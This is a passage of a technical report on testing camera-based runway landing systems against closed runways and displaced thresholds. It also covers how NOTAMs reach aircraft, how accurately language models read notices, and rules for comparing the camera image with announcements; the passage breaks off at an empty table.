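| One end closed | Length closed; chevrons or a cross; traces of old paint | New threshold measured; runway accepted |
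| Displaced threshold | Size of the move; arrows; markers beside the runway | New threshold measured; runway accepted |
| Narrowed or widened | Usable width; side of the works; old edge lines | Edges of the usable strip measured |
| Machines present | Type and size; on the usable part, beyond its end, or beside it | Reported only where they obstruct the landing |
| Just reopened | Fresh asphalt; missing or temporary paint | Runway accepted |

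Complete coverage means testing each type of closure, works and moved threshold in every distance band, since a cross that is plain at 500 m is invisible at 6,000 m. Matching the real distribution is harder, because closures are so rare that a test set with realistic proportions would consist almost entirely of open runways. The developer can keep two sets, one with realistic proportions to measure how often the system rejects open runways and one with many closures, and report their results separately.

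Cappi and colleagues also narrowed their ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth could not render bad weather or realistic nights. They later lifted the restriction by adding a flight simulator. A developer should not exclude closures just because a tool cannot draw the cross on a closed runway, since airports close runways in clear daylight too.

### Photographing closures and matching old notices

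Flights to airports with construction under way give the most trustworthy images. During 2026, a camera aircraft at Northern Colorado could have recorded the runway with its south end closed, then with its north end closed, and later at its full new width. Glacier Park's weekend reopenings would have let a crew film the same pavement open and closed within days, so the differences between the two sets of images would come mostly from the closure.

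To film a closed runway from its own approach path, a crew would need the agreement of the airport and air traffic control, and would have to break off the approach early. A high-resolution camera would therefore be better, because it can resolve a flat closure cross from further out. A crew can also film a closed runway while landing on a parallel one, but the viewing angle then differs from that of a real approach.

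Dated satellite pictures cover far more airports. The developer would look up runway closures in archived NOTAMs, find pictures from the days each closure was in force, and have a person check what was on the pavement. The developer must compare hours as well as dates, because a daytime satellite pass will miss an overnight closure. NOTAMs give these hours in Coordinated Universal Time. Starting from the NOTAMs saves much searching. If one runway in a hundred is closed at any moment, finding 60 closures by chance would take about 6,000 pictures.

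This search also gives an estimate of $m$, the share of closures that have a cross. An approving authority would need $m$ to judge how much a camera can contribute. If 80 of 100 closures in the sample had crosses, the estimate would be 80%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. The sample would underrepresent very short closures, which are the most likely to have no cross.

Videos of landings are a weaker source. Cappi and colleagues took real footage from YouTube, where the upload date may differ from the flight date, so a NOTAM matched to the upload date may not have applied to the landing.

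### Rendering closures from one scenario file

Real images will not cover every row of the table, but flight simulators can supply images for many of the missing rows. The generator that Bougacha and colleagues released reads a scenario file, which is used for all five image sources and gives each image's airport, target runway, aircraft position and attitude, date and time. The file has no entry for the state of the runway, so a developer would have to add the type and place of any cross, the new threshold, the usable width, and the position of each vehicle.

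By default the generator picks random positions, which suits a detector that handles one image at a time. To find the distance at which a system recognises a closure, the developer needs images from whole approaches, which the generator can produce from a supplied list of positions, such as a recorded flight track. An aircraft at 121 knots takes about 92 seconds to fly from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, so a camera taking six pictures a second records about 550. Sixty closures, with one approach each, would need 33,000 images. That is slightly more than one full LARD 2.0 run in one program, which took Bougacha and colleagues 15 to 40 hours on ordinary hardware.

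Most of the work would be editing the scenery. Virtual globes show whatever the satellite photographed, so the developer would have to make the edits in a simulator. Bougacha and colleagues found the simulators' internal navigation and scenery data inaccessible, only partly documented or not good enough to supply runway coordinates. The developer would also have to remeasure the runway corners after each edit, because the automatic labels depend on them.

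In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty by modelling the runways themselves. Their simulation system, built in the game engine Unreal Engine, describes each of six airports by parameters that include the runway's position, size, surface and markings. The developer can change the visible runway and the stored runway data separately, or change both together to create a new airport layout. Changing only the stored data creates what they call a map prior fault, in which the landing system relies on geometry that does not match the scene.

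For works at an airport, the same idea gives four tests:

| | Stored data show the old layout | Stored data show the temporary layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Scene shows the old layout** | Ordinary approach | Works announced but not yet started, or already finished |
| **Scene shows the temporary layout** | Works missing from the database | Works correctly recorded |

Most developers would think to test a missing update, but the top right case is easy to forget. Contractors sometimes start late or finish early, and a system that trusts the new data would then steer towards a threshold that is not there.

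The simulator has the aircraft's true position, so it can calculate where each runway corner should appear in the image and compare that with the network's estimate. Zhu and colleagues supply these calculated positions for every image in an approach. A developer could use them to check whether a network places the threshold at its old position, its new one, or somewhere between.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure of how closely simulated images resemble real ones. A pretrained network reduces each image to 384 numbers, which are used to check whether, for example, a simulated desert airport lies closer to real desert airports than to coastal or urban ones. The measure reflects the general setting, and a cross a few pixels wide would hardly affect it. A better check for closures would be to rebuild several real ones in the simulator and compare the distances at which the system recognises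 the real and rendered crosses. Zhu and colleagues state that their simulated data do not replace validation with real flights.

### Editing real photographs

Test developers can also add closures to real photographs of open runways, which keeps the real camera's noise, haze and light. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) prefer simulators to generative models because generative models need many real images and do not produce labels. Both objections are weaker for editing, because a pretrained editing model has already learned from other images, and the runway's existing labels remain valid unless the edit moves a threshold or an edge.

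No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a generative model to add closures or moved thresholds to approach images. The closest runway work is older: *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (2024) proposes a text-prompted diffusion model, a type of image generator, that creates landing images in harsh weather. Several projects in neighbouring fields have tried parts of the method:

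- *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (2025) paints rare small objects, such as other aircraft, into high-resolution images taken for collision avoidance.
- *Airport-FOD3S* generates debris and blends it into images of airport surfaces, adjusting its size, edges and style, before testing three kinds of object detector.
- *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses two open editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, to add camouflage to vehicles. One type of camouflage was too rare in the models' general training data for its name to work as a prompt, so the team described its appearance.
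- SwRI, a research institute in Texas, passed simulator images of streets through the generator Stable Diffusion XL to change light and weather, with added controls that held the layout in place.

The lighted runway cross may be as unfamiliar to these models as that camouflage, so a prompt for it would probably need the same kind of description.

A flat cross does not need a generative model. The pavement is close to a plane, so the four runway corners, with known positions on the ground and in the image, fix the mapping from any point on the runway to a pixel. Software can place a cross of exact size and then colour each pixel as

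$$I' = (1-a)\,I + a\,C,$$

where $I$ is the original colour, $C$ is the colour of the paint in that light, and $a$ is the share of the pixel that the paint covers. At 3,000 m, all of the larger cross's paint amounts to about 0.6 of a pixel in the 1,024-pixel example, so the edit should barely change the picture. A generative model asked for a cross at that distance might well draw a legible one, and the test would then overstate how early the system recognises closures. Generative models are more useful for things that plain geometry handles badly, such as excavators, broken pavement and the ghosts of removed paint.

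If every closed runway in the training set is an edited image and every open one is untouched, the network may learn to recognise the editing. The developer can reduce this risk by editing open runways too, for instance by adding tyre marks or fresh asphalt, and by keeping a test set of only real closures.

### How far synthetic images helped at night

Chigot and colleagues provide the best available evidence on whether synthetic images can prepare a runway detector for a condition missing from its real training images, in this case night. For training, they had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 American airports and 10,000 images of 199 airports rendered in the simulator X-Plane 12, half by day and half by night. They tested the detectors on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight airports that were in no training set. No detector was trained on real night images.

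Five detectors of the same type were each trained differently. The first used only real images, the second only synthetic images, and the third a random mix of both. The fourth drew equal numbers of real and synthetic images at each training step. The fifth added a penalty that pushes the network to represent real and synthetic runways alike. The scores are average precision, where 100 is perfect.

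| Training images | Real day test | Real night test |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal numbers, with the penalty | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Synthetic images nearly tripled the night score, but the best detector still scored about 24 points lower at night than by day. The four night scores from 42.0 to 43.8 are too close to rank because the test covered only eight airports. The real daytime images barely improved the night score, though they helped considerably by day.

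Chigot and colleagues also trained detectors on synthetic daytime images alone but did not report night scores for them. Some of the gain at night may therefore have come from the larger number of airports in training (199 instead of 19) rather than from the night images.

The result for night landings is hard to transfer to closures. Night changes the whole picture but the detector still only has to find the runway, whereas a closure changes a few pixels and requires the detector to learn a new distinction between two similar runways. The study gives reason to expect that rendered construction works will help a detector find runways with odd paint or new asphalt, but much weaker grounds for expecting rendered crosses to teach it to recognise real ones. Acubed (2025), an Airbus innovation centre, has presented a similar plan to extend an ODD with synthetic images, also using dusk and night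 landings as its example.

### Labelling a closed runway

The developer next has to decide what the network should output for a closed runway.

Leaving a closed runway unlabelled makes it part of the background, which can work only when the cross is legible. Further out, images that look the same have contradictory labels. If half of the distant runways in the training set are closed, the best the network can do is give every distant runway a confidence of about 0.5, a common cut-off for accepting a detection. Detections of open runways would then flicker on and off. The network may also learn other features the closed examples share, such as fresh asphalt or parked machines, and reject open runways that have them. Even when this approach works as intended, the system loses its guidance and cannot tell the pilot why.

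A separate "closed runway" class lets the system report the reason, but distant images cause the same problem because the network must choose between two classes it cannot distinguish.

Labelling every runway as a runway and adding a status avoids most of this. The status can be "cross legible", "no cross" or "too far to tell", and the developer can assign it automatically from the distance, the camera and the size of the cross. The detector still finds the runway in all three cases, so the later stages can compute a pose and work out which pavement the cross lies on. The cross could also have its own label, since *BARS* (2022), a runway dataset, already has classes for threshold markings and aiming markings that are separate from the runway.

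The runway status label should describe what the image shows, not the status given in the NOTAM. If annotators label a runway as closed because of a NOTAM when it has no closure markings, the network can match the label only by memorising the airport or some incidental feature of the scene. The NOTAM status should be recorded in a separate field and used to score the whole landing system.

A scoring rule can cancel the benefit of careful labelling. Bougacha and colleagues propose an extended score that treats runways just outside the ODD as optional. Once the detections are known, the software counts whichever of these runways give the highest score. Their two detectors scored 0.69 and 0.70 under this rule, although one had found far fewer of the optional runways. The rule is sensible near the edge of the approach cone, but if a developer made closed runways optional in the same way, a detector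 that marks all of them would score about the same as one that marks none.

### Three measures for the whole system

Average precision over images cannot show whether an aircraft would have landed on a closed runway. Three measures per approach come closer.

The recognition distance is how far the aircraft is from the threshold when the system first reports a closure that it then keeps reporting until guidance would end. Requiring a steady report excludes chance detections in a single image. The developer should give the median distance, the distances for the worst few percent of approaches, and the share of approaches in which the system never recognised the closure. Converting the distance into seconds before guidance ends makes it easier to judge, since a crew or an autopilot needs time to act.

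The rate of guidance to closed runways is the share of approaches to closed runways on which guidance is still active when the pilot would take over. It should include closures not marked with a cross, because otherwise it measures only how well the system recognises crosses.

The third measure is the rate at which the system rejects open runways, reported separately for ordinary runways and for those under or just after works. Even a low rate on ordinary runways produces many false alarms. Suppose one approach in 10,000 heads for a closed runway with a cross, the system recognises every cross, and it wrongly rejects 1% of open runways. In 10,000 approaches it would give one correct warning and about 100 false ones. Making the system report closures more readily can improve its recognition of crosses but also increase false rejections, so both rates must be measured at the same setting.

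### Counting closures instead of images

Images from one approach resemble each other, and so do images from different approaches to the same runway. Dario and colleagues did not split their images randomly, because pictures of the same runway would have ended up in both the training and validation sets. Chigot and colleagues cut their training set of real images to 1,000 because the rest were redundant. A test of closures should therefore keep each airport wholly in training or wholly in testing, and count closures rather than images.

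Suppose the system recognises every one of $n$ independent closures. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Closures tested, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 60 raises the bound to about 7.7%.

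Counting images instead of approaches would make the same test look far stronger. Sixty approaches of 550 images give 33,000 images, and zero errors in 33,000 independent trials would put the bound near 0.01%. The usual correction divides the number of images by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of images per approach and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The 33,000 images are then equivalent to about 67 independent images if $\rho = 0.9$, and only about 120 if $\rho = 0.5$.

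Closures can be statistically dependent too. The overnight closures in Northern Colorado's first phase would all have used the same short runway. They add variety in light and weather but should count as one closure, or at most a few. Rendering one model of a lighted cross at 60 airports tests only whether the system recognizes that model. The closures must also be a fair sample of those that aircraft will meet, so they should not all come from well-marked sites at large airports.

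Simulation can produce 3,000 closures cheaply, but the resulting 0.1% bound holds only for simulated closures.

For a system that gets its closure information from outside the image, 60 real closures may still be nearly enough to assess the camera's contribution. The camera multiplies the chance of guidance to a closed runway by the earlier factor $1-ms$, where $s$ is the chance that it recognises a cross. Sixty successes show that $s$ is at least 0.95, so with $m = 0.8$ the factor is at most 0.24. Testing thousands more closures could lower that limit only to 0.20. The money would be better spent on measuring $m$ and on testing open runways under works, where 60 successes are still consistent with the system rejecting one runway in twenty.

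## Getting closures and threshold changes to the aircraft

If a landing system is allowed to guide aircraft only to runways known to be open, it depends on the notice of each closure. Someone at the airport has to write the notice, several organisations have to pass it on, and a pilot or computer has to interpret it correctly before the aircraft lands.

### From the airport operator to the cockpit

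At an American airport, the operator enters a NOTAM in the FAA's system with the runway, the condition and the times. The system publishes the notice on a public search page and sends it to commercial suppliers, who pass it to airlines and flight-planning apps. A dispatcher or an app collects the notices for one flight into a briefing, which the crew reads before departure. Closer to landing, the crew may hear about the closure again in the airport's recorded broadcast or from a controller. In Australia, the operator asks Airservices Australia, the national air traffic provider, to issue the notice. The provider's *NOTAM Data Quality Requirements for Aerodrome Operators* sets the rules for this and has a separate section on temporary displaced thresholds.

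The delay depends mostly on people. The FAA promises "near-real time data exchange" in *NOTAM Management Service (NMS)*, a page about its new system, but this covers only the transfer between computers. An airport employee first has to notice the problem and write the notice. A crew that reads its briefing before a five-hour flight then has five-hour-old information on arrival, unless it checks again.

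Closure notices usually go to a pilot, who has to remember them while flying the approach. Engineers have proposed sending the notices directly to the avionics. *System and method of displaying a runway temporarily displaced threshold* (European Patent Office, 2013), a published patent application, describes equipment that receives a NOTAM, stores the distance by which a threshold has moved, and uses it when the pilot selects that runway for landing. The application does not show that any aircraft carries the equipment.

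### A closure notice and a threshold notice, field by field

The table breaks down two notices in ICAO's format. The closure notice, from Denver, is an example in *NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on interpreting notices automatically. The displaced-threshold notice is invented and uses the 600 m move from the earlier calculations.

| Field | Closure at Denver | Displaced threshold (invented) | Meaning |
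|---|---|---|---|
| Q: area | KZDV | Code of the local control area | The airspace region that contains the airport |
| Q: subject and condition | QMRLC | QMTCM | MR is a runway and LC is closed; MT is a threshold and CM is displaced |
| Q: traffic, purpose, scope | IV/NBO/A | IV/NBO/A | Instrument and visual flights; for crews' attention and briefings; concerns an airport |
| Q: heights and place | 000/999, 3952N10440W005 | 000/999, the airport's coordinates | All heights, within 5 nautical miles of the airport's reference point |
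| A | KDEN | The airport's code | Airport |
| B and C | 2301010254 and 2301011200 | 2606030400 and 2608241800 | Start and end: year, month, day, hour and minute in Coordinated Universal Time |
| D | Absent | DAILY 0400-1800 | Hours within that period |
| E | DEN RWY 17L/35R CLSD | RWY 15 THR DISPLACED 600M. LDA 1800M | Free text |

Software can read every field except the last with a lookup table. Those fields show that a runway at Denver is closed and for how long, but only the free text gives the runway's number, and Denver has six runways. The coordinates do not identify the runway because they mark the whole airport and are rounded to the nearest minute, which is about 1.9 km from north to south.

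The start time of 02:54 on 1 January is in Coordinated Universal Time, which is 19:54 on 31 December in Denver, so software that confused the two would put the closure on the wrong day. Such an irregular time also suggests that the closure was unplanned and that the airport wrote the notice when it began.

For the moved threshold, the free text contains the runway's direction, the size of the move (600 m) and the new landing distance available (LDA), but not the point from which the 600 m is measured. If the runway already had a permanent displacement of 150 m, the new threshold could be 600 m or 750 m from the start of the pavement. As calculated earlier, a 150 m error halves the aircraft's height over the new threshold.

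The coded fields can also lack useful information. An issuer who finds no suitable code may enter XX for the condition, so the prompt that Liu and colleagues wrote for runway notices lists MRXX under both "closed" and "restricted". American domestic notices use a different layout, with a keyword such as RWY followed by the runway, the condition and the times. Many of their abbreviations are specific to the FAA.

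### How a digital NOTAM encodes a runway

A digital NOTAM replaces the free text with structured data. It uses the Aeronautical Information Exchange Model (AIXM), which describes an airport as a set of linked objects such as runways, landing directions and points on the centreline. Every object has a permanent identifier and a baseline, which is its normal state. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, explains in its guide to the model that a temporary change, called a TEMPDELTA, is overlaid on the baseline for a limited time. When the overlay expires, the baseline applies again.

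Eurocontrol also maintains the Digital NOTAM Specification, which has one encoding recipe, or scenario, for each kind of event.

| Event | Scenario | Encoding | Left in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full closure | RWY.CLS | Overlay on each landing direction with the status CLOSED, start, end and any timetable | Reason and remarks |
| Closed portion | RWE.CLS | A new, temporary piece of runway with the status CLOSED, linked to its runway | Location and extent of the closed part |
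| Displaced threshold | RCP.CHG | Overlay that moves a point on the centreline | Remarks |
| Changed declared distances | RDD.CHG | Distances attached to a centreline point | Remarks |

A full closure is the simplest of these, because software can find the runway, the status and the hours without reading any prose. In the version of Eurocontrol's encoding rules that covers closures, the overlay first copies the runway's usual availability, with the status NORMAL, and then adds an entry with the status CLOSED. A program that stopped at the first entry would wrongly treat the runway as open.

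The data describe partial closures less well. An earlier version of Eurocontrol's rules puts the location and extent of the closed part in a free-text annotation, and Eurocontrol's *[2.0] [RWE.CLS] Runway portion*, which covers the matching text notice, copies that annotation into field E. The data therefore show that part of the runway is closed, but someone or some software has to interpret a phrase such as "W 900" to find out which part. Eurocontrol's list of scenarios marks this one as needing graphical input, so an operator presumably also draws the closed area on a map. A landing system should require that drawing. The data also omit which landing direction the closure affects, and the text notice names the whole runway if nobody supplies the direction.

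For a displaced threshold, the AIXM model is close to what a landing system needs, since the new threshold position can replace the old one in the runway database. Eurocontrol's *[AIXM-546] Threshold displacement distance* (2022) records that the model had treated the displacement as a kind of declared distance, which may have caused confusion. The approved change adds the distance from the physical start of the runway to the displaced threshold, which makes it clear where 600 m is measured from. However, the change is in AIXM 5.2, and version 2.0 of the Digital NOTAM Specification uses AIXM 5.1.1.

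One construction project can need many events. Northern Colorado's first phase would need events for a closed portion of runway, a moved threshold, new declared distances, a closure with a nightly timetable, a wingspan limit and an ILS out of service. Eurocontrol's *[2.0] [RWY.LIM] Runway usage limitation change* treats the wingspan limit as a restriction, so a program that searched only for closures would miss it. Events can be linked. Eurocontrol's *Purpose and scope* gives the example of a displaced threshold that causes changes in the approach and departure procedures, each of which may be a separate event. If an aircraft received everything except the moved threshold, it would still aim for the old touchdown point despite having the data on the closed portion. The receiving software should therefore check that the set of events is complete before using any of it.

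A developer also has to match the overlay to the aircraft's own runway database. AIXM uses the permanent identifier for this. A database that lists runways only by airport and number would need a conversion table, which the developer would also have to keep current.

### Deployment in the United States and Europe in 2026

The FAA has been replacing two older systems, the US NOTAM System and the Federal NOTAM System, with the NOTAM Management Service. Early users received the new service in September 2025. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA then expected to replace the US NOTAM System in February 2026 and to move all 12,000 users by late spring. It replaced the US NOTAM System on 18 April 2026. *FAA Completes First Phase of New Notam System* (Lynch, 2026) reported in May that the Federal NOTAM System would close later in the year. The project is behind the FAA's 2025 schedule but ahead of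 the previous administration's estimate of late 2027, which MeriTalk's *FAA Claims Victory in First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul* also reports.

For a landing system, the new service has so far changed how notices are distributed more than what they contain. AVweb's *NOTAM System Changeover Expected April 18* reported that notices would keep their current format for now. The FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs* describes digital NOTAM data as a focus of the service, so that suppliers can offer maps and plain-language versions to people preparing flights. Structured notices predate the service in the United States, since the FAA's *Federal NOTAM System TLO Scenarios* already contained sample messages in AIXM 5.1. A developer would have to find out which airports enter threshold changes as structured data and how often they type them as text.

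Version 2.0 of the Digital NOTAM Specification is the reference for CP1, an EU regulation that requires airports and air traffic providers to modernise their systems. Eurocontrol has been building the specification into its own new network and database systems and planned to begin full operation in May 2025. It decided against a formal document review because it held that only implementation can show whether the encoding rules work. It was still correcting open issues in December 2025, and contributors were still commenting in June 2026. Its list of scenarios marks full and partial closures as having no open issues. The entries for displaced thresholds and declared distances have no such mark, though this may mean only that nobody has updated them. An assessor should treat the encoding of moved thresholds as less settled until an implementer shows otherwise.

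### Late, expired, wrong, ambiguous and buried notices

Some airports open and close a runway several times within one project. WGMD's *Easton Airport Closure Update* (2026) reports that the Maryland airport was to close Runway 4/22 from 8 a.m. on 29 October to 8 a.m. on 18 December, but to open it for a festival in mid-November and again for the Thanksgiving weekend. The runway would therefore open or close six times in 50 days. The exact hours of the two temporary openings were not fixed when the closure began, and the airport would announce them at least seven days ahead.

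Hawaii's transportation department planned much shorter closures. According to Maui Now's *HDOT to conduct nighttime runway and taxiway work at Kahului Airport*, Runway 2-20 would close from 12:01 to 5:45 on Saturday and Sunday mornings from 25 July to 16 August 2026. That makes eight closures totaling about 46 hours in a 534-hour period. A system that used only the start and end of the period would treat the runway as closed for more than ten times as long as planned. A closure could also begin after a flight left California and be nearly over when the flight landed. All the work depended on the weather, so the airport might cancel a closure already announced in a notice.

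Unplanned closures are the clearest case of late notice, because nobody can announce them in advance. Changes to the notice system can add delay. The United States switched systems in April, between midnight and 4 a.m. Eastern time. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, told operators that notices active before the switch would remain available through all the normal channels, and passed on the FAA's advice to use its search page for the most timely information. A new closure announced in those four hours, when many runways close for overnight work, might have reached a supplier late.

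Notices can also lapse or disappear too early. If works overrun and nobody extends the notice, every system that relies on it will treat the runway as open. Under Eurocontrol's rules, an operator who cancels a partial closure chooses between two texts, one for a return to normal operations and another for a new notice to follow. Only the operator knows which is right, so software cannot make the choice. A program that deleted the closure on any cancellation would show the runway as usable until the replacement arrived. This could easily happen at Easton if the airport cancelled and reissued its notice for each reopening.

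Notices can still be wrong when the data are structured. Eurocontrol wants software to generate the text from the data, but it allows implementers to let an operator polish the wording, and warns that retyping risks human error. The pilot's text could then conflict with the aircraft's data about the same runway. A digital format would have corrected the Melbourne recording, which described a closed far end as a displaced threshold, only if the operator had chosen the right scenario.

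Ambiguity often comes from what the writer assumes the reader knows. One notice in the *NOTAM-Evolve* data closes Choiseul Bay Airport, in the Solomon Islands, to all operations. It does not mention a runway, so a program that searched for a runway number would find nothing. *Knots*, a related study by the same group (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), collected 12,347 notices from 1,484 airports and found that issuers followed the ICAO format inconsistently and used terms that varied by region. The notices ranged from 3 to 1,541 words.

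The best known case of a crew missing a notice in a long list is Air Canada Flight 759 in July 2017. San Francisco had closed Runway 28 Left that evening, and the closure was in the crew's notices and in the recorded airport information. The pilots overlooked it before they lined up with the taxiway. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that the FAA find a better way to rank notices and present the relevant ones. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called NOTAMs "a bunch of garbage that nobody pays any attention to". The notice was correct and on time, as at Melbourne. Software can check every notice in a long list, so this is the failure that automation could most plausibly remove.

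The whole NOTAM supply can also stop. On 11 January 2023 the US system failed, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about 90 minutes, the first such order since 2001. AVweb's *FAA Completes First Phase Of NOTAM System Overhaul* traces the failure to a corrupted database file. That failure was obvious, but a supplier's feed that froze without an alarm would be more dangerous. The absence of a notice normally means the runway is open, and a dead feed also produces no notices. A landing system therefore cannot treat an empty list as confirmation that the runway is open. It needs a time stamp that proves the feed is live. ICAO notices are also numbered in sequence within each series, so a supplier that receives the full series can detect a missing notice, but an aircraft that receives notices for only a few airports cannot.

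### How well language models interpret notices

As long as much of the content stays in prose, developers may want a language model to read it. Liu and colleagues tested this in *NOTAM-Evolve* on 10,000 notices from 2024, of which 2,500 concerned runways. Two professional dispatchers labelled each notice independently, and a third resolved any disagreements. The model had to turn each notice into a record with the airport, the runway, whether take-offs or landings were affected, and the aircraft and flight types. An answer counted as correct only if every field was exactly right.

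| Method | Runway notices with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Hand-written text patterns | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| NOTAM-Evolve | 16% |

NOTAM-Evolve is a small open model that its developers improved in three steps. A search first retrieves facts about the airport, such as its list of runways, which is how the model works out that closing Choiseul Bay airport also closes its runway. The developers then trained the model repeatedly on its own correct and incorrect answers. Finally, the system rewrites each notice in five ways, interprets every version and takes a majority vote. Without the rewriting and voting, average accuracy over all types of notice fell from 76% to 72%. Training stops when the model reaches a target score on the test set, so the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

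*Knots*, by the same group, reports F1, which combines the share of correct facts a method finds with the share of its answers that are correct. On runway and taxiway notices, text patterns scored 36%. Five language models scored 76 to 82% with instructions alone, and 80 to 84% when the prompt also included five worked examples. Asking the models to reason step by step helped some and hurt others. Differences of a few points mean little, because the group tested on a tenth of its data, which would include only about 130 runway and taxiway notices. Scores on notices about landing aids were much higher, at about 96%.

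These scores include errors in fields that make no difference to a landing, such as domestic or international flights, so they do not measure how often a model misses a closure. In other respects the task was easier than the one a landing system faces, because the records in *NOTAM-Evolve* have no times, no length of closed pavement and no threshold. The instructions also tell the model to treat a partial closure as a full one, which is cautious but would have marked Northern Colorado's usable short runway as closed for months. They list the condition code AH under reopened runways, although in ICAO's code it means that the hours of service have changed, so a notice that limited a runway to 0600–2000 could be recorded as "open".

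Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, several of them small, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) cites studies in which specially trained language models invented facts in 15 to 25% of their answers to technical aviation questions. That figure is second-hand and does not concern notices.

### The error rate a landing function could tolerate

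Suppose software reads the notices and nothing else catches its mistakes. Let $c$ be the chance that the runway in the flight plan is closed at the time of landing, and $r$ the chance that the software misses the closure. The chance of heading for a closed runway is then

$$q = c\,r.$$

In the earlier calculation, $q$ had to be below one in 200,000 for a light aircraft and one in 200 million for an airliner, even with a camera that recognises every cross. If one runway in a hundred is closed at any given time ($c = 0.01$), the software may miss at most one closure in 2,000 for the light aircraft and one in 2 million for the airliner.

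The best system in *NOTAM-Evolve* made an error on about one runway notice in six. Even if only a tenth of those errors hid a closure, it would miss about one in 60, over 30 times too many for the light aircraft. By the rule used earlier for counting closures, showing a rate of one miss per 2,000 with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 closure notices without a miss. Reading all 2,500 runway notices in that dataset without error would support a rate of only about one in 830. The airliner's figure would take about 6 million notices, too many for dispatchers to label.

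A language model should therefore never declare a runway open. It can be useful for adding possible closures that the coded fields missed, provided it cannot remove any. Its mistakes then cause unnecessary diversions, and a person can review the doubtful notices before departure. Confirmation that a runway is open should come from structured data that ordinary software can decode and engineers can verify.

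Even an aircraft that reads every notice correctly may have out-of-date information. If a runway closes without warning once in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, and stays closed until the aircraft arrives, data that are $a$ hours old at landing have about an $a/2400$ chance of missing the closure. For five-hour-old data, that is about one in 500. To keep the chance below one in 200,000, the data would have to be less than 43 seconds old, and an airport employee cannot write a notice that fast. For sudden closures, the aircraft needs a controller who can order it to climb away, as Northern Colorado had during its works. Many small airports have no tower, so a pilotless aircraft landing there would need some other live confirmation from the ground.

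## Comparing what the camera sees with what has been announced

A landing system should check the camera's output against current information about the airport. An aircraft without a pilot should land only if it passes this check. A system that assists a pilot should run the check on every approach and display the result, but the pilot can keep the final decision in some cases. There are serious arguments against making the check mandatory, and the answers to them affect how a developer should build it.

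### Arguments for a mandatory check

Some closures, especially short ones, leave nothing for a camera to see, and a notice may be the only warning that reaches the aircraft.

When a threshold has been temporarily moved, the landing system has to check what the camera sees against airport notices even if the new paint is perfect, because the aircraft needs the temporary measurements published in those notices.

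Notices and cameras can also each reveal problems that the other misses. A notice can rule out a closed runway hours before departure, even if the runway has no closure markings, while a camera can detect a truck that drove onto an open runway a minute ago or machines still at work after the notice has expired. The comparison is a short rule that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, unlike the network whose output it checks.

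### Arguments against it, and replies

A mandatory check makes the system depend on notices, which can arrive late, lapse early or contain mistakes. If a notice is missing, though, the aircraft is no worse off than it would be without the check. An empty list of notices does not prove that a runway is open, so the check needs a third result, "unknown", for when the feed has no recent time stamp, the information is too old, or the software cannot decode a notice.

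The check will also cause unnecessary go-arounds and diversions. If one runway in a hundred is closed at any moment, and one closure notice in twenty is still in force after the runway has reopened, the check would wrongly refuse about one approach in 2,000. Most of these refusals would happen during flight planning, when it is easy to choose another runway or call the airport. False alarms from the camera are more disruptive because they come in the last seconds of an approach.

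A data link could also make the system less independent. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* presents camera guidance as a complement to satellite navigation, especially where satellite signals are jammed or degraded, and a feed of notices could fail at the same time. This is a smaller problem for a simple closure, because the feed affects only whether the aircraft may land, not its computed position. If the feed fails, the runway's status becomes unknown. A forged notice that a runway is open would not override a cross in the image, and a forged closure would cause a diversion. Moved thresholds are harder to handle because a wrong notice can shift the point where the aircraft aims to land. The system should therefore use new runway measurements only if the image agrees with them.

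Pilots and controllers are already responsible for knowing which runways are open. The guide to Garmin's G1000 NXi cockpit displays, for example, warns that the displayed data may not include the latest notices and that pilots must check them. But the crews at Melbourne and San Francisco had the right notices and still missed the closures. Many small airports also have no controller, and a pilotless aircraft has nobody on board to take this responsibility.

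Once a system checks notices, pilots may read them less carefully and take the absence of a warning as confirmation that the runway is open. The display should therefore show the runway's status and when it was last checked, such as "open, checked 14:05", so that pilots can tell a successful check from one that never ran.

### What to do in each case

The announced state of a runway at the expected time of landing can be open, closed or unknown. "Open" includes the announced threshold and lengths, so if the airport has moved the threshold, the system must load the new position before it compares the announcement with the camera image.

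The image also has three states: normal, signs of closure, and unclear. It is normal if the runway matches the current measurements, the aircraft is close enough for the camera to make out a cross, and the camera finds no cross or obstruction. It shows signs of closure if there is a cross on the selected runway, a vehicle on the usable part, or a threshold that conflicts with the stored one. In all other cases the image is unclear, including for most of the approach, when the aircraft is too far away to make out a cross.

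For a system that assists a pilot, these actions seem reasonable:

| Announced state | Image normal | Signs of closure | Image unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Give guidance | Stop guidance and warn; the pilot goes around unless certain that the sign concerns other pavement | Give guidance with a message that the camera has not confirmed the runway |
| **Closed** | Withhold guidance and show the notice; the pilot can restore guidance after the airport or a controller confirms that the runway is open | Withhold guidance and warn | Withhold guidance and show the notice |
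| **Unknown** | Give guidance with a standing message that the runway's status is unconfirmed | Stop guidance and warn | Withhold guidance |

Without a pilot, the system needs stricter rules:

| Announced state | Image normal | Signs of closure | Image unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
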